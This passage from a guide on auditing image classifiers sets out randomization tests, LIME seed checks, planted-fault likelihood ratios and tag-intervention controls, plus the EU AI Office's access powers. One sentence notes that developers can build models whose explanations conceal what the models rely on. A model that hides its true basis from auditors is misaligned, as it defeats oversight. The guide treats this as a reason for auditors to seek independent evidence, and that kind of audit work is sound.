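| Run the parameter randomization test | Weights that the auditor can overwrite |
| Plant a fault | Weights, training code and suitable data |

An auditor who uses LIME because the model's weights are unavailable cannot randomize those weights to run the randomization test. The developer could instead host a randomized copy of the model for the auditor to query, since LIME needs only outputs. The auditor would have to trust the developer to randomize the right layers, but could at least check that the copy's accuracy has fallen to chance.

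The auditor can also run a check without the developer's help, by shuffling the recorded outputs among LIME's masks and refitting the linear model many times. This shows how large LIME's coefficients get when the masks and outputs are unrelated, and the real coefficients should be clearly larger. The check only separates signal from sampling noise and cannot show which layers matter. Nobody seems to have published a test of either workaround.

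The 2026 amendment gives some auditors a legal way to get more access. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the European Commission, may order companies to provide access to their systems and to explain them, though the provision does not mention weights. The Office can also appoint independent auditors. These powers cover only the systems it supervises, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms or search engines. Companies that give the Office misleading information in reply to a request risk a fine, which is another reason to avoid submitting a map that does not depend on the model.

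Developers can also build models whose explanations hide what the models rely on, so an auditor who has reason to doubt the developer needs other evidence.

### A procedure for an audit

The steps below combine the tests that have the best support. There seems to be no published trial of the whole sequence.

| Step | Published support |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a question about the model's outputs | Theory |
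| 2. Randomize the model's parameters and compare signed scores | Experiments on many networks |
| 3. Compare the result with repeated runs on the trained model | Evidence that LIME varies between runs, but no full trial |
| 4. Plant a known fault | Experiments |
| 5. Confirm each finding by changing the input | Theory and experiments |

An auditor should ask a question specific enough to test, such as "Does adding this tag to a healthy patient's X-ray change the diagnosis?" rather than "Does the network look in the right place?" The auditor should also record the explanation method's settings, because they change what its scores mean. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* organizes such settings by what they define, including what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with and which neighbourhood counts as local.

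The auditor should randomize the parameters of the actual model and test it on the kind of images it receives in use, since Yona and Greenfeld found that the result depends on the data. The auditor should start with the output layer and, for LIME, compare segment coefficients rather than pictures.

LIME's scores vary with the random seed, so an audit needs to repeat the explanation on the trained model and measure how similar the runs are. LIME is sensitive to the model's parameters only if randomizing them lowers the similarity clearly below that level. Methods such as the gradient give identical maps on every run, so they need another reference point. Arun and colleagues, for example, used the similarity between maps of different patients.

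An auditor can test an explanation method with a planted fault by training one copy of the model to rely on a tag and another not to, then generating explanation maps for both copies on the same tagged images. If the tag stands out in 45 of 50 maps from the copy that relies on it and 15 of 50 from the other, the likelihood ratio (LR) is 3. If it stands out in none of the other copy's 50 maps, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, so the auditor should assume an LR of about 15 rather than infinity.

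These estimates are probably optimistic, because a planted tag tends to be cleaner than a cue a network picks up by accident. Several networks of each kind would also be better than one. When Adebayo's group made this comparison with hospital tags, the maps from the two kinds of network often matched the tag almost equally well. An auditor who gets a similar result should stop using the method for this question and test the tag directly.

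The auditor can test whether the network relies on the tag by adding or removing it and counting how often the prediction changes. Any edit to an image can change the prediction, so a control is useful, such as a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image. If the tag changes 40 of 100 predictions and the control patch changes 5, the network almost certainly relies on the tag.

If the map does not highlight the tag, the auditor can use the results from the planted fault to calculate how much less likely it is that the network relies on the tag. If maps highlight the tag in 45 of 50 cases with the fault and 15 of 50 without it, a map without the tag has a likelihood ratio of 1/7, which lowers a 10% suspicion to 1.6%. This reduction applies only to the tag. The network could still rely on the patient's position or the make of the scanner, and the auditor would need to plant those cues too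 before drawing conclusions from their absence from a map.
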